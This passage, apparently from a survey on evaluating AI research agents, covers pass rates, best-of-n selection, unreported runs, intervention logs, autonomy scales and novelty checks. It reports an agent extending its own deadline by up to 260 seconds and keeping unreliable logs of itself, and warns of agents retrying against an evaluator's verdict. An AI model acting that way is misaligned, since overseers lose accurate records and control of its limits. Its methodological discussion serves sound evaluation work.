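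Counting smaller units doesn't solve the problem. *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) reports that all ten of its research projects completed the workflow and that 99.2% of 130 background jobs finished. Both figures are completion rates, not pass rates. The 130 jobs come from a small set of projects, and jobs in the same project can fail for the same reason, so the second figure is less reliable than it looks. The sample for completing a whole project is still ten, and the true rate could be as low as 74%. The developers attribute the perfect score to a controlled development dataset.

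Small samples also make comparisons uncertain. Liu and colleagues' result of two acceptable papers out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and their result of seven out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Human help probably improved the results, but ten topics are too few to determine by how much.

It is easy to report a range with a percentage. For example, when a human check agreed with the automatic labels in all 90 cases examined, Wang and colleagues reported 100% agreement (range 95.9% to 100%).

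### Best-of-n results and missing runs

Many developers run an agent several times on a topic and report the best result. If each run passes with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the agent in the worked example, whose whole-workflow rate is 14.4%, this gives 37% for the best of three runs and 79% for the best of ten.

Evaluators can also require an agent to succeed in every run instead of at least one. *STAGE* (2026), which studies business workflows, reports the average success rate over three runs and the share of cases that succeed in all three. An agent that passes 80% of the time would pass at least one of three runs 99% of the time, but all three only 51% of the time. The 99% figure may matter to someone who can easily check the output and discard failures, but someone who has to rely on each result should look at the 51%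 figure.

Liu and colleagues report results for single runs and for the best of three runs on the same ten topics. With nobody intervening, single runs produced eight valid papers and two acceptable ones. The best of three runs produced ten completed papers and three acceptable ones, and the mean score rose from 4.03 to 5.62. Liu and colleagues explain the method and warn readers not to mix the two sets of results. If the runs were independent, the number of acceptable papers should have risen from two to about five. The smaller improvement might be chance, or the agent might fail on some topics every time, in which case rerunning it would help less than this calculation suggests.

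A system can reasonably run three times and automatically pick the best paper, but the three runs then count as one attempt by a larger and more expensive system, and the evaluator should grade only the paper it picks. The formula assumes that the system will recognise a good paper if it produces one, which may not be true.

Unreported failed runs are a more serious problem because readers can't correct for them. The agent in the worked example would need about 35 runs, on average, to produce five successes. A developer could publish only those five papers without saying anything false, and a reader might infer a success rate of 100%. A third of the systems in the audit by Ding and colleagues disclosed no selection rule, so readers can't rule out that their developers omitted failed runs.

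The best protection against selective reporting is to announce the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Fujimura's rule was to report every run for which the system sent a start message. Fujimura also lists the 13 development runs before the evaluation. These shouldn't count toward the pass rate, because the instructions were still changing, but they show how much work it took to reach a version that could finish five times in a row.

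### What to put in each cell

A cell in a coverage table should give the number of runs, the standard, the pass rate, the human interventions and a link to the artifacts. The table below gives these for the experimentation stage of Cedar, one of the invented systems from earlier, and for complete runs of Fujimura's system.

| | Cedar: experimentation (invented) | Fujimura's system: whole workflow |
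|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20, on 20 topics | 5, after 13 development runs |
| Standard | A rerun gives the same accuracy to within one percentage point | A complete paper; an AI reviewer can regenerate the numbers in the first draft |
| Passed | 12 of 20, 9 of them unaided | 5 of 5 |
| Interventions | 3 repairs to code | Broad research area set in advance; no research advice during the runs |
| Artifacts | Link to code, logs and result files | Link to the five papers and their records |

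Someone compiling a large table could shorten Cedar's entry to "12/20 (9 unaided), rerun within 1 point, 3 repairs", with a link. If they can't find one of these facts, they can write "not disclosed", as Ding and colleagues did.

The standard deserves the most attention because it can change the result completely. Fujimura asked two external AI reviewers whether each paper would be accepted at the main track of a leading venue in its field. Neither gave a clear "yes" to any paper, so the same five runs would score 0 of 5 under that standard.

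Evaluators should describe human interventions as well as count them, since fixing a typo and changing the research question shouldn't count equally. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials science, sorts interventions by role, such as correcting a simulation or redirecting the goal.

The linked artifacts should let readers count the runs and interventions for themselves. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) recommends logging everything and includes an instruction for the agent to add a new entry for each session without deleting or summarising earlier ones. But agents can make mistakes in their own logs. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took the times from records kept outside the agent's session.

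### Cost and repeated stages

Some groups can clearly afford this many runs, though developers may object to the cost. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to each of eight agents. They took all 800 runs through six stages without human intervention and kept every artifact. Each agent tried each task once, a sensible use of a limited budget because 100 runs on different tasks show more about an agent's general ability than 100 runs on the same task.

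Reading the results was harder to afford, so human experts labelled the failures in only 50 of the runs. Fei and colleagues checked an AI judge against those labels, then used it for the full set. Agreement on individual types of failure was good but imperfect, with a kappa of 0.75. An evaluator with less money could grade a random sample of the runs by hand and report the sample size.

Other tests are too expensive to repeat often. *ResearchFlow-Eval* allows up to 72 hours and a graphics processor for each end-to-end run, and ran each system only twice on a task. Laboratory experiments can cost far more. A table can still include "2 runs" so that readers know to be cautious, whereas a tick doesn't show how few runs it is based on.

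Late stages are especially hard to evaluate because few runs reach them with sound earlier stages. In 20 runs of the agent in the worked example, we would expect fewer than four to reach reporting with every earlier stage sound. Evaluators can get more evidence from stagewise runs, which start each stage from supplied reference inputs. They should label these results separately, since inputs taken from a published paper may be better than anything the agent would produce, even when it passes the earlier stages.

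Another objection is that research doesn't move through five stages in order. AutoResearchClaw, for example, can revise an experiment or go back and choose a new hypothesis. A single run can include up to 20 rounds of experiments, so it's unclear which round the pass rate should describe.

If an agent repeats stages, the simplest approach is to grade the final version of each one, meaning the version the manuscript relies on, and to record how many times the agent repeated it. The whole-workflow formula still works because it depends only on whether those versions passed, not on when the agent produced them. Evaluators can also report the pass rate for first attempts, which is useful to anyone who has to pay for the repeats.

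If an agent working in a loop sees the evaluator's verdict and keeps trying until it passes, the result is a best-of-n score that looks like a single run. Evaluators can avoid this risk by setting the maximum number of rounds in advance and hiding their verdicts until the run is over, as Wang and colleagues did. An agent that goes back because its own checks found a problem should get full credit for the corrected version.

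## Identifying and counting human help

An unaided pass rate is only as reliable as the record of human help used to calculate it. People can influence a run months before it starts and can still affect the result after the agent has finished writing, and they don't always think of this as help. For example, a researcher who gives an agent a clean dataset may think she has only set up the test.

### Where people enter a run

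The table lists the usual points of entry, roughly in the order they occur.

| Point of entry | What a person does | Ticks it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Names a field, a problem or a question | Hypothesis generation; also literature grounding, if she supplies the papers |
| Starting code or baseline | Supplies a working program, or a paper to improve on | Hypothesis generation; experimentation |
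| Data | Chooses, cleans or labels a dataset | Experimentation |
| Instructions | Rewrites them after watching trial runs | Whichever stages the new wording addresses |
| Approvals | Lets a plan or a result go forward | Hypothesis generation for a plan; validation for a result |
| Repairs | Fixes code or equipment | Experimentation |
| Choice among outputs | Decides which run or manuscript to show | Validation |
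| Editing | Rewrites text, draws figures, corrects citations | Reporting |
| Rebuttal | Answers the reviewers | Reporting; also validation, if the answer needs new analysis |

Starter code influences which ideas an agent pursues, because it makes some experiments easy and others hard. A baseline paper influences them further. Jr. AI Scientist starts from one, so somebody has already found a problem worth working on, a dataset that can show progress, and a score to beat. An agent that beats the score may deserve full credit for the experiments, but it had a good deal of help with the hypothesis.

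Approvals are a form of human help, because a person who could have refused has checked the plan. They are easy to overlook because a "yes" adds no content. An agent that asks for permission ten times and hears "yes" each time has had ten human reviews, and the run might have gone differently if nobody had been there to ask.

Choosing among outputs belongs under validation because that stage is meant to reject weak results. Yamada and colleagues did some of the validation themselves when they picked workshop submissions from The AI Scientist's manuscripts.

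Arguably, no research is unaided by this standard. Supervisors give doctoral students topics, data and baselines, and the students still get credit for their theses. This is a reason to state where the unaided part begins, since a bare tick could mean "unaided from a given baseline" or "unaided from a one-sentence topic", both of which are respectable claims. Fujimura similarly separates setting the research area, choosing a specific question within it and selecting which outputs to report. A person can make one of these decisions and leave the other two to the agent.

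### Keeping an intervention log

A useful log records when a person acted, why, exactly what they did and what changed as a result. An entry such as "minor fixes" is nearly worthless, because a reader can't tell whether someone corrected a file path or rewrote the loss function. Here are four entries from an invented run of Cedar:

| Time | Reason | What the person did | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
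| 3 h | The access key expired | Entered a new key | The same job resumed |
| 11 h | Training diverged | Cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 | The job finished, and its result is in the manuscript |
| 30 h | The agent asked whether to drop a strong baseline | Replied "keep it" | The main comparison still includes the baseline |
| 48 h | The draft was weak at the deadline | Allowed 24 more hours | The agent ran two more experiments |

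Entering the key was logistical help, while changing the learning rate and answering the question about the baseline were scientific help. The answer about the baseline was only two words long but may have mattered more than anything else in the log, so the number of words a person types is a poor measure of how much they contributed.

A workable test for an intervention is whether someone who had seen none of the agent's outputs could have made it by following a rule written before the run. Fujimura's five evaluation runs do well on this test. After the start messages, the research agent received 19 messages in total. Twelve were instructions to resume after a usage limit, two were instructions to resume after the model had been at capacity, and five passed on a review written by another AI system. The resumption messages had fixed wording, and a separate management agent sent all 19. The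 human did nothing during the runs except set an access key and open a terminal.

Deadline extensions are harder to classify. If every run gets another day under a rule set in advance, the extension only lengthens the time limit. If a person grants the day after reading a draft and judging it inadequate, the agent learns that its work isn't good enough yet, and that judgment is part of validation. The extension that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) granted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* falls between these two cases, because the agents had already rated their own drafts as weak and listed what they would do with more time.

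An evaluator can avoid much of this argument by saving the draft at the original deadline and grading both versions. Similarly, for repairs, the evaluator can copy the whole run before anyone changes the code and let the unrepaired copy continue. This takes more computing time, but it lets the evaluator enter a measurement in the effect column instead of a guess. In a laboratory, nobody can copy a half-finished experiment, so the effect has to remain an estimate, and the log should label it as one.

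Whether fixing a scaffold bug counts as human help depends on what the row in the coverage table evaluates. If the row is for a model alone, the fix is equipment maintenance and doesn't count as help. If the row is for a product that includes the scaffold, the bug is the product's failure, and the person who fixed it helped the product pass.

Software can keep part of the log automatically. *SciForge* (2026), from a team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a research workbench that records the software version, parameters, environment and random seed for each of the agent's actions. The workbench also records each human review decision and the reviewer's role, and a result moves from "candidate" to "certified" only through such a review. A reader can therefore see which claims a person approved and what evidence existed at the time. The record covers only what happens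 inside the workbench. If a colleague suggests an idea over lunch and someone types it into a prompt, the log will contain the prompt but not the source of the idea.

An empty intervention log is good evidence that a run was unaided only if someone was responsible for recording interventions. Tables should therefore use different symbols for "no interventions" and "no log kept".

### Help given before the measured run

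Even a perfect log of a run omits the help people gave while developing the system. Fujimura's 13 development runs show how much this can matter.

Between those runs, Fujimura revised the instructions and recorded why. The part that changed most was the sentence or two about where to look for a question. Four of the runs show what happened to the agent's candidate questions:

| Development run | Research area in the instructions | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
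|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 of 2 in mathematics | A classical probability problem |
| 4 | Computer science, with "AI-era problems" welcome | 9 of 16 about AI or tools for it | Errors in the editing tools of coding agents |
| 10 | Computer science, for researchers and practitioners | 9 of 15 about computer systems | Savings from caching in workflows |
| 11 | No field, with a hint about societal problems and open data | 14 of 15 about society | Monitoring of PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals, in drinking water |

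Fujimura calls these observations rather than controlled comparisons, because the model and other parts of the instructions also changed between runs. The change from run 10 to run 11 is the most informative, since the model and its environment stayed the same, although the new instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to take its topics from the run's own resource limits. Still, none of the candidates in run 11 matched any from the previous two runs, and the new hint probably had much to do with that.

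The most common complaint in reviews of the development papers was that the main result followed from definitions or from how the data were produced, so Fujimura added a check for this problem to the procedure for choosing a question. If a person had told the agent during an evaluation run that its result followed from its definitions, the log would have recorded this as scientific help. When the same advice is in the instructions, it counts as part of the system and the log does not record it.

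There is a good case for counting it that way. Every scaffold and every model contains human knowledge. Advice written in advance has to be general, whereas a person watching a run can respond to the exact mistake. Fujimura also froze the instructions after a pilot run, so nobody could adjust them to rescue a later run.

But freezing the instructions doesn't remove what people put into them. In the five evaluation runs, the agent wrote 77 candidate questions, and all 77 concerned society or the environment. Four of the five studies it chose used satellite data in the same recently developed form. The agent formulated its own questions without advice, but within an area that a person had chosen after trying several others. Fujimura draws much the same conclusion, and argues that the human choice of area becomes "small, explicit and testable".

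A fair entry for the hypothesis column would be "5 of 5 unaided during the run; area set in advance; instructions revised over 13 development runs, then frozen". To show that the tuning was not specific to one area, a developer could run the frozen procedure on another. Fujimura expects that a narrower setting would produce narrower questions but has not tested this.

The research agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra criticised its five best candidate questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the first draft. GPT-6 Astra's comments never changed which question the agent chose, but in every run they changed how the agent compared or measured things. None of this is human help, so the run still counts as unaided. But the tick reflects the use of three models and a long set of instructions, so crediting only the research agent's model in a table would be wrong.

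### Two autonomy scales with the same labels

Many surveys give each system a single autonomy level instead of listing interventions. Two of the surveys already discussed use labels that run up to L4, but *AutoResearch AI* puts The AI Scientist at L2, while Ding and colleagues put it at L4 in their audit.

The scale in *AutoResearch AI* depends on who controls the work and who vouches for it:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
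|---|---|---|
| L0 | Human only | People lead, do and check everything |
| L1 | Human-led, AI-assisted | AI helps with bounded tasks such as searching or drafting |
| L2 | Human-verified, AI-executed | AI does substantial work; people decide whether it is valid |
| L3 | AI-led, human-assisted | AI coordinates most of the workflow; people handle exceptions |
| L4 | AI-autonomous | AI does routine research from start to finish without needing people |

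The AI Scientist stays at L2 because people still have to verify its output. To reach L3, a system must produce scientifically credible work without people routinely checking each important step.

Ding and colleagues define L4 as a closed loop, in which the results of one step determine the next. The AI Scientist qualifies because it revises its plan after each experiment, regardless of how good the revisions are. Of the nine systems they place at L4, seven have what they call mechanical loops, where the system reruns work in response to its internal scores. The developers of an eighth claim more but offer no external check. Only CAMEO, the materials platform that predates language-model agents, has a loop in which an outside measurement determines the next step.

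A system can be rated L4 on this scale and still involve people. Only three of the 24 systems in the audit had no identified point of human entry, so at least six of the nine L4 systems had one. *AutoResearch AI* uses the same label for a system that can do routine research without people, and according to that survey, no current system has reached this level.

Both ratings of The AI Scientist are correct under their own rules, but quoting "L4" without the rule is misleading. A reader who knows only the definition in *AutoResearch AI* will take it to mean an autonomous scientist, when the evidence is that a program reads its own results and tries again.

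*AutoResearch AI* also assigns each system the lowest level that the evidence supports. This is a sensible defence against exaggeration, because a developer can't earn a higher level just by connecting more modules. However, missing evidence counts against a system in the same way as evidence of failure, so a capable system with poor documentation may get the same level as a weak one. The rule also places many systems at L2. SWE-agent, which edits code, shares that level with both versions of The AI Scientist, so the level is little use for choosing between them.

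Fujimura's system would probably also get different ratings on the two scales. Its agent revises its work in response to a critique and a review, which looks like a closed loop. In *AutoResearch AI*, however, the system would most likely stay at L2 under the lowest-level rule. Nobody checked the intermediate steps, which might suggest L3, but finishing without checks doesn't make the work credible, and the outside AI reviewers did not clearly endorse any of the five papers for a leading venue.

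Even coders using the same scale often disagree about a system's level, so a short list of the points where people intervened may be more useful than a label. The list takes up more space, but readers can apply their own rule to it.

### Zochi's conference paper

The start-up Intology reported in 2025 that its research agent Zochi had written a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics. Main proceedings are harder to get into than workshops.

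Descriptions of how much people helped can differ, even within a single source. Kirgis and colleagues write in their main text that human involvement was limited to manuscript preparation, but their table a page earlier also lists human involvement in internal review and the rebuttal.

The narrower description is more favorable to Intology. If people only prepared the manuscript, they became involved after the agent had chosen its hypothesis and run its experiments, so their help doesn't undermine the ticks for those stages. Only the reporting stage would be in doubt, and how much would depend on what they did. Rewriting the argument would raise more doubt than redrawing a figure.

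The wider description doesn't affect the experiments either, but it changes what we can conclude from the acceptance. In a rebuttal, authors answer the reviewers' objections before the conference makes its decision, and reviewers sometimes raise their scores in response. An acceptance that follows a human rebuttal therefore partly reflects the work of the people who wrote the rebuttal. The reviewers' scores from before the rebuttal would be better evidence of the manuscript's quality, and developers who enter agents in peer review could publish both sets. If colleagues also read several drafts and decided which was ready to submit, they did some of the agent's validation.

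Acceptance at ACL is still a strong result for an agent in 2025, even with people helping on the manuscript and the rebuttal. It is much better evidence for a tick under experimentation than for a full row of unaided ticks.

### Anthropic's enzyme finding

In September 2026 Anthropic announced its first result from a new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an enzyme system beside an array of repeated DNA. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic states that Claude found the new system "autonomously" and "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

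In the search, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the agents found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. No scientist could have read that much material in a day, and the agents' role in the search is the best-supported part of the claim.

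Whether the tick for hypothesis generation is justified depends on what "high-level direction" included. The phrase could cover "look for something unusual in these genomes" or "look for this family of enzymes next to repeated DNA", and the second would have supplied most of the idea. Reading the prompts would settle this, and they belong in the content column of an intervention log.

The agents found the pattern by computation, so they did that part of the experimentation themselves. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists". A single tick for experimentation would credit the agents with the lab work as well as the computational search, so a table that covers biology probably needs a separate column for each.

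Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". According to a widely shared post cited by MIT Technology Review, finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and finding out what it does is harder. Anthropic acknowledges in a later version of its page that the function is still unknown. The agents produced a promising hypothesis, but experiments had not yet shown what the system does.

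A more serious challenge came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, which according to Bot Mutiny had gone on for four years. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude. Anthropic denies this, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Mestre has still stopped using Claude.

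It is easy to confuse whether Anthropic's agents were first with whether they had help. If Mestre's team had already found the pattern and the agents found it independently, the search was unaided but the result was not new. If the Copenhagen work was unpublished, a literature search couldn't have found it, so missing it wouldn't be a failure of literature grounding.

If details from Mestre's conversations had reached the model, human help would have entered before the run began, and no log of the run would show it. A matching result is weak evidence that this happened, because two groups searching the same public DNA databases can easily find the same thing. The transcripts could provide better evidence, since they might show whether the agents came upon the pattern in the sequence data or looked for it from the start. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before the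 conversations.

In fairness to Anthropic, the company presented the work as early results, disclosed that people run the laboratory, and did not claim to know what the enzyme system does. It also wrote that its new way of doing biology has agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process". That sentence describes the research programme rather than this particular search, so it doesn't contradict the claim of autonomy, but it does make "Claude autonomously discovered" a poor summary of how the laboratory as a whole works.

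### Company-wide shares of AI-led work

AI companies have also begun to publish figures for their entire research effort. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

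Anthropic and Google DeepMind counted different things. Anthropic's 26% is the share of research and development work that Claude led under human supervision. Google DeepMind's 88% is the share of code changes that a person steered or contributed to. A project that Claude led and a person corrected halfway through would raise both numbers, so subtracting 88 from 100 doesn't mean that Google DeepMind's AI does 12% of the work alone while Anthropic's does 26%.

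Suppose a company does 100 pieces of work in a month, each of which ends in one code change. AI leads 26 of them, and a person steps in on 14 of those. People lead the other 74. The company could then report both that AI led 26% of the work and that 88% of the code changes needed a person.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate depends on how well a model can identify who led a project from the records it is given. Someone who thought through a problem on a walk and then typed one line to Claude might leave a record in which Claude appears to have led. Human raters would have some of the same difficulty, but having people rate a sample of their own projects would show how large the error is.

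Google DeepMind's figure is closer to a count of interventions, since it depends on whether a person took part at all. It also shows how doing the work differs from doing it unaided, because AI wrote most of the lab's production code in the same period. But a change that needed one approving comment may count the same as one that a person redesigned, and counting code changes leaves out much of research, including choosing what to build.

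Neither figure can fill a cell in a stage-coverage table, because a company-wide share averages over thousands of tasks, many of them routine. The share can rise because the agents improved or because people gave them more of the easy work.

### Disclosure forms

Authors can supply some of the missing detail. The byline of the *SciForge* manuscript credits its own software and two AI models, and is followed by the words "Guided and Verified by Humans". This is more candid than most bylines, but "guided" could mean anything from choosing the topic to dictating the conclusions.

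The organisers of Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI system as first author, asked authors to report how much of the work was done by humans and by AI in hypothesis development, experimental design and implementation, analysis and interpretation, and writing. For each stage, authors chose one of four categories: almost entirely human (95% or more), mostly human, mostly AI, or almost entirely AI. They also described the limitations they had noticed in the AI.

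A form like this takes a few minutes to fill in and is better than a tick, because authors can report an AI-written manuscript and a human hypothesis in the same table. But its categories are wide. "Mostly AI" covers anything from just over half to 95%, and authors must decide for themselves what the percentage measures. Someone who wrote one decisive sentence in a long exchange with an agent could honestly choose either end of the scale.

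The form also leaves out two of the points where people most often intervene. It has no row for choosing among outputs, so an author who ran an agent fifty times and submitted the best manuscript could mark every part as almost entirely AI. It also can't cover the rebuttal, because authors fill it in when they submit. Conferences could fix both problems by asking how many runs the authors started and sending the form out again after the final decision. Authors who kept an intervention log could answer from it instead of from memory.

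## Testing the literature review and the hypothesis

Literature grounding and hypothesis generation are easy to complete because a language model can always produce a list of references and an idea. Passing them is harder because the references have to be real and relevant, and the idea has to be new and the agent's own.

Suppose Cedar, the invented system from earlier, writes a literature review with 40 references. An evaluator can test it in three ways:

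| Question | Measure | Cedar's result |
|---|---|---|
| Does each cited work exist? | Precision: real references out of all references | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| Does it support the sentence that cites it? | Support rate: supported citations out of all citations in the text | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| Does the review include the work that matters? | Recall: works the review cites out of all works on an expert's list | 12 of 20 (60%) |

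An agent could get 100% on the first two tests by citing three textbooks accurately, so neither means much without the third.

### Whether the references exist

Early language models often invented references. Walters and Wilder checked 636 by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). The problem is worst for recent papers, which are also the most likely to have anticipated an agent's idea. In *GhostCite* (2026), models had invented 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025.

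Web search helps a great deal. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in answers to 100 research queries. They counted a link as invented if it failed and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy. The rates ran from 3.0% to 13.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate and gave about 113 links per query, so its reports averaged about 15 invented links each. The rate for OpenAI's deep research agent was only 3.5%. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but some could be too high, because a failed link to a real page that was never archived would also count as invented.

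These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and the problem is now easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

Evaluators should check every reference, since a spot check can easily miss a few bad ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that invented references are spread across many papers, with a modest share in each, rather than concentrated in a few. If two of Cedar's 40 references are invented, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss both about 76% of the time.

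### Whether they support the text

To measure whether citations support the agent's claims, an evaluator has to compare each citing sentence with the cited passage, because a working link doesn't show that the page contains what the agent attributes to it. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to count partial matches. With a yes-or-no question, an evaluator tends to accept papers that are merely on the same topic.

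*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale for a similar task, comparing a claim in a proposal with one in an earlier paper. From lowest to highest, the levels are unrelated, shared topic only, partial coverage, strong coverage with minor details missing, and full coverage. An evaluator could use this scale and count only the top two levels as support.

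Liu and colleagues' audit of novelty checks also measures how well a check supports its claim that an idea has already appeared in a particular paper. They rewrote 95 published papers as new-looking proposals, in four versions each, and placed each original in a pool with up to 19 other papers. They then ran the novelty check from the first version of The AI Scientist, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. It correctly rejected all 380 proposals. Although it could name up to three papers each time, it named the original for only 292 proposals (77%) and gave the wrong evidence for the other 88.

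### Whether the review found the important work

For a recall test, the expert should list the expected works before seeing the agent's review and mark those that would change the research plan. Without those marks, a review could include 19 of 20 listed works and score 95% while omitting the paper that had already reported the proposed experiment.

Conference reviews are a good source of such works. Liu and colleagues collected 160 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, for which a reviewer had named an earlier paper that established one of the submission's contributions. They rewrote each submission as a proposal and gave it to the novelty checks with 20 papers, including the one the reviewer had named. The AI Scientist's check put that paper first for 20% of the proposals. The best existing check put it first for 47%, and that check rejected about 80% of the proposals.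 Ranking the papers by how similar their text was to the proposal put it first for 37%.

Most of the checks name a paper only when they reject a proposal, so a lenient check will score badly on this test even if it identified the right paper. Because the pool of papers is small, the test also doesn't measure the hardest part of a literature review, which is finding the right paper among millions.

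### Judged novelty, actual novelty and truth

A hypothesis's judged novelty, actual novelty and truth are easy to confuse. Judged novelty is how new the hypothesis seems to a rater, while actual novelty depends on whether anyone has already published it. For example, The AI Scientist has labelled micro-batching (training a model on very small groups of examples) novel, although it is a known technique. A hypothesis can also be new but untested, like the proposed function of the enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found.

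A sensible standard for this stage is that the hypothesis is new, that an experiment could show it to be wrong, and that the agent wrote it down before seeing any results. The hypothesis shouldn't need to be true, because a good experiment can refute a reasonable idea. Only novelty requires knowledge of the whole field to check, and nine of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues audited reported any way of checking it.

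### Keyword search and the 2025 evaluation of The AI Scientist

The first version of The AI Scientist checks whether an idea is novel by searching Semantic Scholar for up to ten rounds, reading up to ten results per query. It labels the idea novel if it finds no clear match, so a search that misses relevant papers can make an existing idea look new.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave the AI Scientist a small program that predicts film ratings and two seed ideas, and asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommendation software. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten ideas and labelled all 12 novel, but at least four were already known, including both seed ideas.

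One of the seeds was e-fold cross-validation, a way of testing a model with less computation. The resulting manuscript cited none of the existing papers on it, although they used that name and were available on Semantic Scholar. The seven manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of their 34 total references were from 2020 or later. The other five ideas never reached a manuscript because their experiments failed with coding errors.

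Beel and colleagues used one dataset, one research area and a model from May 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Liu and colleagues audited the same kind of check with a newer model. They tested the checks on the disguised papers and on 400 AI-generated ideas that later papers had at least partly realised. A good check should reject the disguised papers, accept them once the originals are removed from the pool, and accept the 400 ideas.

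| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Rejected after removing the original | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

AutoResearchClaw's novelty check compares words, so it misses most papers once someone has rephrased them. Beel and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's check accepted known ideas as new, but it now rejects about half of the ideas that researchers went on to pursue.

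The filter in the third row comes from the idea generator in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) reports that the filter discarded only about 1% of proposals when run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the audit, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rejected nearly everything. Liu and colleagues also replaced each system's live search with their fixed pool, so the model is not the only difference between the two results. Without live search, the audit also can't show whether agents would now find the e-fold papers.

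ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own system, but its results on these tests do not differ significantly from CoI-Agent's. Its main advantage is judging each claim in a proposal separately. Good research usually combines new ideas with old ones, so a check that rejects any proposal overlapping with earlier work would reject most good research. When Liu and colleagues added one known contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov accepted 91, CoI-Agent accepted 76, and The AI Scientist's check accepted 18.

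### Expert panels

Experts can recognise an old idea under a new name, but their judgments of novelty vary widely. In their first study, Si and colleagues recruited 49 language-technology researchers to write one idea each and had an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. Another program rewrote all the ideas in one style. Then 79 researchers, including some who had written ideas, wrote 298 blind reviews.

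On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.62 for novelty and the human ideas 4.86. The 0.76-point difference was statistically significant and moderate in size, at a little over half a standard deviation. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The agent submitted its top-ranked ideas from the 4,000 it generated per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

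Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-generated proposals and papers were copied and to look for the sources. In 12 of the 50 (24%), the experts found that the method matched earlier work or borrowed heavily from it, and the earlier work's authors confirmed this. The 12 included two of the four example proposals that Si and colleagues had published and three of ten papers by The AI Scientist. The closest copies had all passed an automated search.

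Such instructions probably make experts more likely to see copying, although with limited time they will also miss some. All 50 documents were AI-generated, so the study doesn't show whether human proposals would have done better if experts had read them with the same suspicion.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether the high ratings held up after the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the resulting papers and code.

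| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

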